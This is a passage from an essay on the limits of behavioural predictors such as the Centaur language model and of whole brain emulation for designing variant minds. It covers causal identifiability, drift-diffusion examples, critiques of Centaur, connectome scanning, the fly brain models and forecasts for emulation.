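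Experiments can also leave counterfactual questions open. If half the patients in a large trial recover with a drug and half recover without it, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent the recovery of everyone else. A patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway in the first case, but not in the second. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, however many patients took part.

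Each level determines the levels below it. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) points out that counterfactuals determine the effects of interventions, and that observation is just an intervention that changes nothing. But a lower level usually can't determine a higher one without further assumptions. Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved this in 2022, and *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) calls the result the causal hierarchy theorem. Roughly, if someone picked a structural causal model at random, there would be zero probability that complete data from one level would answer every question at the next level up.

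The theorem does not stop researchers from answering particular questions of a higher level if they already know something about the causes at work. Suppose they know that a single factor Z influences both X and Y, and that nothing else confuses the picture. They can then work out the effect of an intervention from observations alone:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

To estimate the effect of one variable on another, researchers can compare people who have the same value of Z, a factor that influences both, and then average over the values of Z. But they must know from some source other than the observations that Z is the only such factor.

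Psychologists have better data than a diary provides, because they choose what their participants see, often at random. A model trained on the results can answer some questions about interventions, such as how people would respond to a larger prize. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, a psychologist who changes the prize intervenes on the input I. Building a variant mind requires knowing what happens after a change to f, the rule that takes the mind from one state to the next, and experiments on I may reveal nothing about that.

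### Two systems that behave alike

A standard model of quick decisions makes the gap exact. Imagine a participant who watches a cloud of moving dots and has to say whether it is drifting left or right. In the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff brought into psychology in 1978, noisy evidence builds up in the participant's head until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. The model has three main quantities: the drift v, which is how fast evidence for the correct answer builds up on average; the boundary separation a; and the noise s. If the evidence starts midway between the boundaries, then

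error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(va/s²)),

mean decision time = (a/2v) · tanh(va/2s²).

A wider boundary separation makes the participant more cautious. She needs more evidence before answering, so she takes longer and makes fewer mistakes. We can compare two systems, A and B, before and after somebody adds 1 to the boundary separation of each.

| System | v | a | s | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
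| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 seconds |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 11.9% | 0.76 seconds |
| A with a raised by 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4.7% | 1.36 seconds |
| B with a raised by 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7.6% | 1.06 seconds |

Before the change, A and B show the same observable behaviour, including the same distribution of decision times, even though every quantity in B is double its counterpart in A. Each path that the evidence might take in A has an equally likely counterpart in B that climbs twice as high. Because B's boundaries are also twice as far apart, both paths reach a boundary at the same moment. No one could tell the two systems apart from even a perfect record of their original behaviour, yet the same change makes them decide differently.

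Making the task harder would not distinguish A from B either. If the experimenter blurs the dots, halving the drift in both systems, both make 26.9 per cent errors and take 0.92 seconds on average. Their results will match for any stimulus, as long as the drift in B stays double the drift in A. By changing the input, she can learn only the ratios v/s and a/s, which are the same in both systems.

Modellers often treat A and B as one system described in different units, and fix s at a conventional value so that they need not choose between them. This works for proportional changes. Widening the boundaries by half, for example, gives 4.7 per cent errors and 1.36 seconds in both systems. But a drug or an electrode acts on something physical, and its effect may not be proportional. Suppose that the evidence is the firing rate of a group of neurons, and that a drug raises the boundary by ten spikes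 a second in every brain. The drug will change a brain with a low boundary more than a brain with a high one, even if the two behaved identically before.

In this example, one experiment of the right kind would be enough. Someone who knew that the drug added exactly 1 to the boundary, and then saw the errors fall to 4.7 per cent, could conclude that she had system A and work out the effect of any other change to v, a or s. A brain has far more than three quantities, and biologists find that real neural circuits can also produce the same behaviour from many different internal settings, which they call degeneracy.

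The example also applies to emulations. B emulates A even by Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition, because doubling every value only relabels the states. The owner of B can learn what adding 1 to a value in A would do, but only if she knows about the doubling and adds 2 in B.

### A predictor trained on ten million choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. It has a far greater range than the drift-diffusion model. To train it, Binz, Akata and colleagues collected the records of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote every session as text. A typical record in this collection, called Psych-101, gives the instructions and then lists what the participant saw, chose and won on each trial. Most of the studies concern learning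 and decision-making, but some cover memory and other subjects.

The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had already trained on a vast amount of text, by training it further on the new records. They left Llama's 70 billion numerical parameters unchanged and added a small set of new ones, 0.15 per cent as many, which they adjusted to improve the model's predictions of the participants' choices. They scored only these predictions, so training did not reward the model for writing good instructions. The training took about five days on one graphics processor.

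Binz and colleagues score models by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. They average the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to participants' choices. A model that gives two options equal probability scores 0.69. The first test used about a tenth of the participants, whose records the team had kept out of the training. Later tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101.

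| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a new participant made, while the specialised models gave it about 57 per cent. Centaur beat them in every experiment but one. It also did well on six kinds of experiment unlike any in its training, including moral decisions and economic games, and its uncertainty about a choice was a good predictor of how long people took to make it.

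The team also let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back to it in place of a person's. In the horizon task, a slot machine game, it earned about as much as people do, an average of 54.12 against 52.78, and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. It correctly predicted players' moves in economic games 64 per cent of the time for humans and 35 per cent of the time for an artificial agent with matching statistics. People who had done the original version of this prediction task also found the artificial agent harder to predict.

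Finally, they looked for signs that Centaur resembles people internally. They used its internal activity during a task to predict brain scans of people doing the same task, and it predicted the scans better than Llama's activity did. If Centaur's parts corresponded to parts of a brain, it might be more than a behavioural predictor. But this result comes only from observation, and two systems whose activity rises and falls together can still respond differently when somebody changes a part, as A and B do. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call the comparison with the brain speculative and say that Centaur's makers did not try to map its structure onto the brain's.

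### What Centaur has learned

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like her. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one slot machine pays out more often than another until the two swap without warning. After a few losses, a player notices and changes machines. A simple model which predicts that she will usually repeat her last choice will be right on most trials, because she rarely switches. But if the model plays the game itself, it tends to stick with the same machine long after the other one has become better.

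Namazova and colleagues gave Centaur this game with a single swap halfway through 100 trials. Centaur predicted the choices in their test data better than Llama did, but when it made its own choices, it adapted less than Llama. In some runs it never switched from the first machine. The test data came from a mathematical model of learning, so this result does not directly compare Centaur with people. Their next experiment used human data from the horizon task, in which people explore more when they know they have many turns left and make better choices as the turns go by. Centaur did not properly reproduce either effect, even though the task was in its training data. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like play in the same task. Both reports may be correct, because a player can earn a human-like total without its choices changing from turn to turn as people's do.

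A third experiment used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which participants work out a sorting rule from feedback and must notice when it changes. Centaur, which had not been trained on this test, kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones far more often than people do. A specialised model was better at both predicting people's choices and doing the task itself. Namazova and colleagues also say that the usual comparison puts specialised models at a disadvantage, because it uses the same parameters for everyone, whereas psychologists normally fit such a model to each person separately.

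In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu find that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models comes from patterns in the sequence of a person's past choices. Centaur still beat those models when Xie and Zhu removed the task description, but it did worse than them in some tasks when the past choices were removed.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had fitted people best. They removed the instructions in one condition, left only the sequence of choices in another, and in a third replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without instructions or with the misleading order, and on two with only the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding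 conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not really understand instructions.

Their evidence for the cues is strong, but the misleading instruction is a less convincing test of understanding. Centaur is meant to predict a participant's choices, and the record still showed her choosing other letters, so it was reasonable to infer that she was ignoring the instruction. Centaur also did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original text, so the instructions made some difference. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thinks that the research programme survives but that the burden of proof has shifted to its supporters.

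These shortcuts can fail when someone tries to predict the effects of a change. In the diary example, someone who wanted to know whether the woman would worry on a given night could check whether she was awake. This would work every time until she took the drug. Likewise, a person's last ten choices may be an excellent guide to her next one, because they all come from the same habits. If those habits changed, her old choices would no longer be a good guide.

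### A model that could learn anything

Other critics object that Centaur has too few limits. Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, say it lacks even the most basic mechanistic constraints of human cognition, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. The news story *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025) reports two of their tests. People can usually remember about seven digits after hearing them once, while Centaur recalled up to 256. In a reaction-time test, the researchers could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond, which no human could do.

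Such tests are about right for the purpose of building variants because, like the variants, they go well beyond the experiments that Centaur learned from, though its makers might call them unfair for that reason. People's limit of seven or so digits presumably comes from how some part of the brain works, and a designer who wanted a person with a longer memory would need to know which part. Centaur can predict how people with the limit behave without having the part that imposes it.

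Orr and colleagues turn this into a general objection. They compare Centaur with Soar and ACT-R, two long-established theories of the mind written as computer programs, whose parts stand for supposed mechanisms such as memory stores and rules of action. Theories like these rule out some behaviour. Orr and colleagues say that under any serious theory, people can't remember a longer list of words better than a shorter one, or find their memories of events growing clearer with time. Centaur could learn either pattern from suitable data. They conclude that it leads towards a single model of behaviour "sans cognition".

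They support this by noting that the model has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in Psych-101. That figure exaggerates the model's freedom, because the team adjusted only the added parameters, about ten per choice. Another of their points is harder to answer. The people in these experiments often saw pictures and responded under time pressure, but Centaur got a written transcript. In one task, for example, 463 people pressed a key or held back as signals appeared. Strictly speaking, then, Centaur and the participants did not do the same experiment, and nobody has tested whether people behave the same way when given the written version.

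On the day the Centaur paper came out, before most of the detailed tests, Binz agreed in an interview with The New York Times (2025) that the model does not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". He hopes that it can serve as a benchmark for new theories, and he said that his team was enlarging the collection of experiments fivefold. When Live Science asked the team about Liu and Ding's findings, it received no answer in time for publication. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) again questions whether a model that matches people's behaviour must share their mechanisms, and urges researchers to examine what such a model was trained on before they interpret its scores.

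More data would probably help with some of these failures. A larger collection could include tests of memory for digits, and a model trained on it might forget at the normal rate, which would make it a better predictor. But its makers would still have to find out whether any part of it did the same job as some part of the human brain. Olivia Guest, a co-author of van Rooij's, told The New York Times that prediction is "a red herring" because no theory of cognition went into building the model. That goes a little too far, since a good predictor can help people find an explanation.

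### From a prediction to an explanation

Binz and colleagues give an example from an experiment in which participants chose between two products after reading verdicts from four experts, some more reliable than others. The team asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to suggest how people were deciding. It suggested that participants counted the favourable verdicts and, in a tie, followed the most reliable expert. Turned into a formula, this rule fitted the data better than the strategies in the original study but much less well than Centaur, scoring 181.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better.

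The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In these, people had picked the product with fewer favourable verdicts because a more reliable expert liked it. So the team replaced the strict rule with a blend of counting the verdicts equally and giving more weight to better experts. The blend scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and a reader can understand it.

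It can also answer "what if" questions. Suppose that the best expert likes only product X, while the second and third best like only product Y. Someone who counts the verdicts equally prefers Y by two to one. Someone who gives the experts weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, as one of the strategies in the study does, prefers X by 1 to ¾. If a fraction w of a person's judgement comes from the equal count and the rest from the weighted one, then X leads by

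(1 − w)/4 − w,

which is positive when w is below 0.2. A designer who wanted somebody with more respect for expertise would know which number to lower, and by how much.

She would not yet know whether anything in a person's head corresponds to w. The team inferred the blend from choices, and A and B show that different mechanisms can produce the same choices. To find out, somebody would have to intervene, perhaps with a drug or an injury that seems to affect only one of the two habits, and see whether people then change as the formula predicts. Centaur helped produce a hypothesis worth testing this way.

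### Models of particular people

Building a variant of a particular person requires a model of that person, but most psychological models describe people in general. Popov (2023) argues that a theory of memory should convince psychologists only if it precisely predicts what individual people will do in any new memory task or manipulation. He would let the theory set its parameters for each person from a standard battery of tests, but not readjust them for the new task. Centaur can infer something about a person from their earlier choices in the same experiment, but Psych-101 contains little other information about them. Binz and colleagues say they would like to add facts such as age, personality traits and socioeconomic status, so that a model could learn how individuals differ.

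With those facts, a user could try to design a mind by describing Ann exactly as she is, changing "anxious" to "calm", and having the model predict what this new Ann would do. The prediction would be based on people in the data who resemble Ann but happen to be calm, and they may differ from her in other ways. Suppose that poor sleep makes people both anxious and reckless, and that anxiety has no effect on recklessness. The calm people in the data sleep well, so the model will predict that a calm Ann would take fewer risks. But a drug that removed Ann's anxiety without changing her sleep would leave her as reckless as before. The user needs P(reckless | do(calm)), but the model estimates P(reckless | calm).

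A theory that met Popov's standard might avoid this mistake if its parameters stood for real causes. If Ann's tests showed that she learned slowly from her losses, and the theory contained a learning rate with a known basis in the brain, its user could raise the rate and work out how Ann would behave with faster learning. But a theory could also pass every test Popov proposes with parameters that only summarized Ann's answers. It would then predict Ann correctly in each new task but be wrong about what she would be like after an operation.

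Someone who doesn't care about Ann and only wants a system that behaves in a new way has a much easier job. She can retrain the predictor, as Binz's team did when they turned Llama into Centaur in five days. The same procedure might produce a convincing imitation of people who have never existed if the records were doctored so that participants never minded losing money. It might do equally well with records of people who remember long lists better than short ones, although no serious theory of memory allows for such people. So successful training would not show that a human mind could be like that, let alone which change to a human mind would make it so.

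## Copying a brain from its parts

Binz and colleagues built Centaur from records of people's choices, and nobody knows whether any part of it corresponds to a part of a person. Whole brain emulation instead copies the brain part by part, giving every neuron and synapse a software counterpart that responds as the original did.

### Knowing the parts but not the whole

Sandberg and Bostrom laid out this plan in 2008, after a workshop in Oxford the year before. They say a team would need a database of the relevant low-level facts about one brain and the local rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next. They assume this would be enough without a total understanding of the brain, an assumption they call "non-organicism."

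They give the example of neurons that fire in rhythm with one another. These rhythms may help the brain combine features, such as the colour and shape of a ball, into a single object. A team that had never heard of this theory could still build an emulation with the rhythms in it, because correctly simulated neurons would produce them. Similarly, a typist who knows no Hungarian can copy a Hungarian novel without a mistake, as long as she knows which marks on the page are part of the text.

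Sandberg and Bostrom leave open which details of a brain are like the accents. They list eleven levels of detail at which a model could work. At level 1, the model represents information and reasoning in the abstract, as early AI programs did. At level 4, it has separate neurons that fire, joined by synapses that can change in strength. Level 5 adds the electrical workings of each cell, including its ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. Level 7 adds protein concentrations, level 10 single molecules and level 11 quantum effects. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought a level between 4 and 6 would be enough, though two expected to need level 8 or 9 at first.

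A team working further down this list needs more data and computing power but less understanding of the brain. At level 1, the team would have to know what each region of the brain computes, which may be extremely complicated. At level 10, it could rely on the mechanics of molecules, which physicists understand well, but it would have to track an enormous number of molecules.

Sandberg and Bostrom set out the criteria for success in steps. A team would first compile an inventory of the brain's parts and a complete scan, then combine them in a database. The first emulation would come next, and would produce basic activity typical of a brain, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. The next steps are the species generic emulation and then the individual emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom also list three achievements that they choose not to examine: an emulation that could hold down a human job,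 one with conscious experience, and one that counts as the same person as the original.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that the plan seems feasible mainly because people assume that a connectome, the brain's wiring diagram, would be enough. But a connectome leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond and can switch a whole circuit on or off. They affect every neuron and synapse in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Mandelbaum also quotes two supporters of connectome research, who concede that drugs can quickly make people sleepy, tranquil or excited, probably without changing the connectome.

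*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes an experiment on worms that supports him. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head directly while recording activity across its brain. They measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons and often found differences from what they would expect from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act away from synapses.

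Sandberg and Bostrom can accept all this, since their levels 5 and 6 include far more than wiring. Mandelbaum calls this kind of position "subneural functionalism", the view that the processes that matter to the mind happen below the level of whole neurons. He says it undermines non-organicism, because the lower the level, the more a team has to know. He is right that the team would need more data, but it would not necessarily need a better understanding of the whole. Similarly, a typist copying a Hungarian text has more to copy once she learns that accents matter, but she still doesn't have to learn Hungarian. The plan would fail if the important details were too small to scan or simulate, and Mandelbaum says that copying a brain molecule for molecule looks entirely unfeasible.

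Mandelbaum also worries that copies would lack motivation. Desires seem to involve feelings, so a copy without feelings might have no desires. It might have no beliefs either, since on many theories a belief is partly a state that combines with desires to produce action. Such copies would be "giant calculators", and their owners could not reason with them or tempt them with rewards. To influence them, people would have to study the mechanism in finer detail, which non-organicism was supposed to make unnecessary. However, this argument assumes that the copy has lost something that affects behaviour. If an emulation reproduces what every neuron does, including the effects of serotonin and dopamine, it will answer questions and pursue rewards as the person would have, whether or not it feels anything. If those effects are missing, Mandelbaum may well be right that nobody could steer it.

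### Scanning

Researchers who want to emulate a human brain have two main tasks. The first is scanning, which would record the state of every neuron and of about 170 trillion synapses. If each synapse took 100 bits to describe, the list of synapses would fill about 2 petabytes, or two thousand one-terabyte drives. The images used to compile the list would need far more space. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, about a million times as much.

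In the usual method, technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, describes this correction as the slowest step. Correcting one fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, and a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches, can take 40 hours or more. At that rate, correcting the 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain would take a million people over a year.

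Schons says PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. It would have to fall to $10 to map a whole mouse brain for a billion dollars, and to one cent to map a human brain for the same amount.

Electron microscopes also show very little of the brain's chemistry, the part Mandelbaum worries about. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, may help. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, which swells the tissue to as much as twenty times its size. They can then see synapses with an ordinary light microscope and use fluorescent dyes to mark particular proteins, such as the receptors that respond to a neurotransmitter.

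So far, researchers have complete maps only of small nervous systems. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced in September that Google and its partners had published a map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. It covers about 166,000 neurons and is the largest brain map to date. The largest human sample mapped at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of a brain. It contains some 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104.

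### Finding the rules

A scan shows a brain at one moment, and a dead brain at that. To set the copy going, a team also needs functionalization, that is, finding the rules by which neurons compute and change. The rules for fast signalling are much easier to find than the rest. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used a very simple version of them to model the brain of a fruit fly. Each neuron i has a voltage v_i and an input g_i, which follow the rules

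dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T,

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ,

g_i ← g_i + w_ji each time neuron j fires.

When no input arrives, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value V_rest (−52 millivolts) at a speed set by T (20 milliseconds). The input fades faster, at a speed set by τ (5 milliseconds). If the voltage climbs to −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to the resting value. Shiu and colleagues set w_ji, the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, to 0.275 millivolts per synapse, with a minus sign if neuron j inhibits its neighbours. With these values, a single signal has to arrive through about 160 synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire, though fewer are enough if several signals arrive close together.

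For decades, physiologists have checked rules of this kind by putting an electrode into one cell and recording from it for a few seconds. They still disagree about how much detail a model needs. For instance, the equations above treat each neuron as a single point, but a neuron's branches may do some computing of their own.

The connection strengths w_ji never change in the fly model, but in a living brain they do. A synapse can become stronger or weaker for a second or so after use, and for hours or longer when an animal learns. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones. The rules for these slower changes, called update rules, are much harder to find. The methods that show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to follow the same synapses over days. The changes also depend on genes and newly made proteins, which sleep, stress,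 hormones and drugs can affect. Neuroscientists have formulas for how synapses respond to certain patterns of stimulation in the laboratory, but they don't know whether these formulas hold for natural activity.

A model with frozen synapses cannot learn. If a real fly is repeatedly given a smell followed by an electric shock, it comes to avoid the smell. In the fly model, each shock would set off a burst of activity, but once this had died away, every voltage would be back at −52 millivolts and every w_ji would be the same as before, so the shocks would not affect later behaviour. A frozen copy of a person might be able to finish a sentence, because activity that circulates among neurons can hold information for a few seconds, but it could not remember the conversation.

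The update rules matter for building a variant because they may account for many of the differences between people, such as how fast someone learns or how long a fright stays with them. Slightly wrong rules might also create a variant by accident, because a copy that starts out exactly like the original could gradually become different, much as people's moods and habits can change when they take a drug for years.

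Researchers will not find all these rules just by recording more normal activity. Zanichelli and colleagues say that such recordings are often consistent with more than one set of values for a model's parameters, and that researchers also need to activate or silence chosen neurons. Systems A and B posed the same difficulty, because the two decision-makers behaved alike until somebody moved their boundaries.

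### Why there is still no digital worm

Schons thinks any brain emulation must include a wiring diagram, some cells other than neurons, modulators such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model of any animal has all of these. Critics often point to the worm C. elegans, which still has no satisfactory emulation even though its wiring diagram was published in 1986.

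He blames a shortage of data. The worm's head swings from side to side as it crawls and its body bends into loops, so researchers lose track of its neurons. Their best recordings cover about half of the neurons in a worm that is held still, and less than a third in one that moves freely. Worms also differ from one another more than people often assume. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can vary between worms of the same age and sex, and nobody knows how much this matters for a model.

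The most advanced worm model is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, in a body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm senses a chemical and zigzags towards it, and its movements affect what it senses next. Zhao's team checked five of the neurons against electrode recordings and worked out values for the others by grouping similar neurons. They then used an optimisation program to find synaptic properties that reproduced activity recorded in real worms. The model's activity therefore matches those worm recordings partly because the program fitted it to them, and other synaptic properties might have matched equally well.

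Zhao's team also altered the model by removing the synapses, the direct electrical links between cells, or the neurons' branches. Each time, the model's activity broke down and the worm had trouble moving forward. This is some evidence that the parts do what they should, but such large cuts would probably stop any model from working. BAAIWorm has only one behaviour and does not learn. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the phrase "whole brain" for models with at least 90 per cent of an animal's neurons, and BAAIWorm has fewer than half.

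### Switching neurons on and off in a fly

Shiu and colleagues carried out much more precise tests on their fly model. The model covers the 127,400 neurons of the FlyWire connectome, which other researchers had reconstructed from a single fly. Software had predicted which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and hence whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. The team took nearly every other value from earlier experiments and models. The only number they could adjust freely was the voltage change per synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts.

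The team concentrated on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the team made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire, MN9 fired too. To test whether this depended on the real wiring, they shuffled the connection strengths at random a hundred times, and MN9 fired in only one of the shuffled versions.

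The researchers then made the same changes to the model and to living flies, and compared the effects. To activate a type of neuron, they bred flies in which those cells carried a light-sensitive protein, and shone a light on the flies. They silenced neurons in a similar way.

| Change | Prediction from the model | Result in living flies |
|---|---|---|
| Activate one of 106 types of neuron | 11 types extend the proboscis | 10 of the 11 did |
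| | 95 types do not | 91 of the 95 did not |
| Silence one of 11 types while the fly tastes water | 6 types reduce the response | 5 of the 6 did |
| | 5 types do not | 4 of the 5 did not |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types in the activation test, or 95 per cent. Predicting "no" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87 per cent, because most neurons in a brain do not move the proboscis. The stronger evidence for the model is that it identified 10 of the 14 types that do move it, with only one false alarm. Of all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91 per cent agreed with experiment, or 84 per cent without the activation test.

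Some of the correct predictions were surprising. One group of taste neurons responds to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to it. In the model, activating these neurons made MN9 fire less. When the team activated them in real flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to weak sugar. Flies still responded to strong sugar, as the model had also predicted. Activating bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response even to strong sugar.

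The model was also accurate about grooming. Two groups of touch neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that helps to trigger grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group strongly excited that neuron, and recordings from living flies showed the same, although the direct connections alone might suggest that both groups would excite it. When Shiu and colleagues silenced three inhibitory neurons in the model, the second group excited the grooming neuron as well. Nobody has yet made this change in a living fly, so the prediction is untested.

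Each of these tests estimates the effect of an intervention, which Pearl writes as P(y | do(x)), and not just a fly's next move. The team could check each estimate by making the same intervention in a fly. The tests also support non-organicism, because the team built the model without a theory of feeding, although they did have to know which neurons detect sugar and which move the proboscis.

The model's mistakes also show what it leaves out. It wrongly predicted that activating a neuron called Phantom would have no effect. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that helps to drive MN9, so activating Phantom may release the third from inhibition. But every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to suppress. The model also failed to show that a neuron called Usnea matters for feeding. The team disabled a gene that flies need for making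 neuropeptides, only in Usnea, and the flies responded as if Usnea had been silent. Neuropeptides are small proteins that act as modulators, and Mandelbaum says a connectome leaves out this sort of chemical effect. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly on any circuit that depends heavily on modulators or on constant background inhibition.

Other researchers fill in missing values by training. Lappalainen and colleagues, publishing in the same year, built a network from the wiring of the fly's motion vision system, with 64 types of cell and tens of thousands of neurons. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), combining the wiring with training on a task was enough to predict neural activity across the system. Shiu and colleagues note that models of this sort usually need a clearly defined task and have many more adjustable numbers than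 theirs, 734 in one case. To choose the task, a modeller has to know what the circuit is for, which is easier with motion vision than with most things a human brain does. Training therefore requires some of the functional understanding that whole brain emulation was meant to do without.

### The fly with a body

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company that works on brain emulation, showed a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and began to eat. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* said the behaviours came from the emulated brain's "own circuit dynamics", and that the underlying model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy.

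The brain in the video is mainly Shiu and colleagues' model, and Shiu worked on the project. The 95 per cent figure probably comes from the test of 106 types of neuron, which shows only whether a fly would extend its proboscis. Eon's team joined this model to Lappalainen's visual network and to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body that other researchers had published. Every 15 milliseconds, their program passes signals from the body's senses to the brain and from the brain to the body.

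Eon Systems describes the result much more modestly than the headlines do. Taste and touch signals pass through the brain model and affect when the simulated fly turns, grooms and eats, but separate programs, trained to imitate the movements of real flies, control how the legs move. The team steers these programs using the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has over a thousand of them. The team set by hand how strongly each signal affects movement, and they describe the visual input as "somewhat decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. The simulated fly cannot learn, and the model largely leaves out internal states such as hunger. Eon compares its method to predicting what a car will do from the positions of the steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine.

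So the video usefully shows several published models working together, but it does not show a complete emulation of a fly. The combined model would also be a poor tool for designing a variant. Rewiring the brain model might change when the fly walked, but it would not show how the new wiring would affect the fly's gait, because the gait comes from the imitation programs. The missing circuits may matter a great deal. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports on a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in June 2026, which suggests that distributed local circuits, rather than central direction from the brain, control much of the fly's behaviour.

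### Mice, people and forecasts

Researchers have modeled only particular regions of the mouse brain, such as a column of visual cortex with 50,000 neurons. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. Schons now thinks new methods could do it in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

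In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The researchers had no human connectome, so they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The project shows that a computer can simulate that many simple neurons, but the simulation is not an accurate model of anyone's brain.

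In mammals, scanning is likely to get ahead of functionalization. A team can take as long as it needs to scan a dead brain, but it can't record every neuron in a living one, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that to remain impossible for the foreseeable future. They propose to learn from worms, fish and flies how a neuron's shape, connections and molecules determine what it does, and then apply this to scans of larger brains. One group has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then scanned the same animal's brain, so that others can test whether its structure predicts its activity. The plan depends on what is learned from fish also being true of people, which nobody has shown.

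Schons gives rough forecasts for the first convincing emulations.

| Brain | When | Cost | How far off he might be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or young fish | within 3 to 8 years | about $100 million | |
| Mouse | the 2030s | about $1 billion | ten times the cost, ten more years |
| Human | the late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars | ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

He calls these figures optimistic, and the last two depend on success with a smaller brain first. The Allen Institute says scientists now regard a human emulation as only a matter of time. Schons's error bars, which extend to the end of the century, don't justify that much confidence. He also warns that modeling a neuron accurately might require hundreds of molecular labels, rather than the few that researchers had hoped for.

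His forecasts are for generic brains. He expects the first emulations to combine measurements from many individuals, because no single brain will supply enough data, and to lack the memories and personality of any one of them. If running one produces a mind, it will already differ from the mind of each individual measured.

### Changing a running copy

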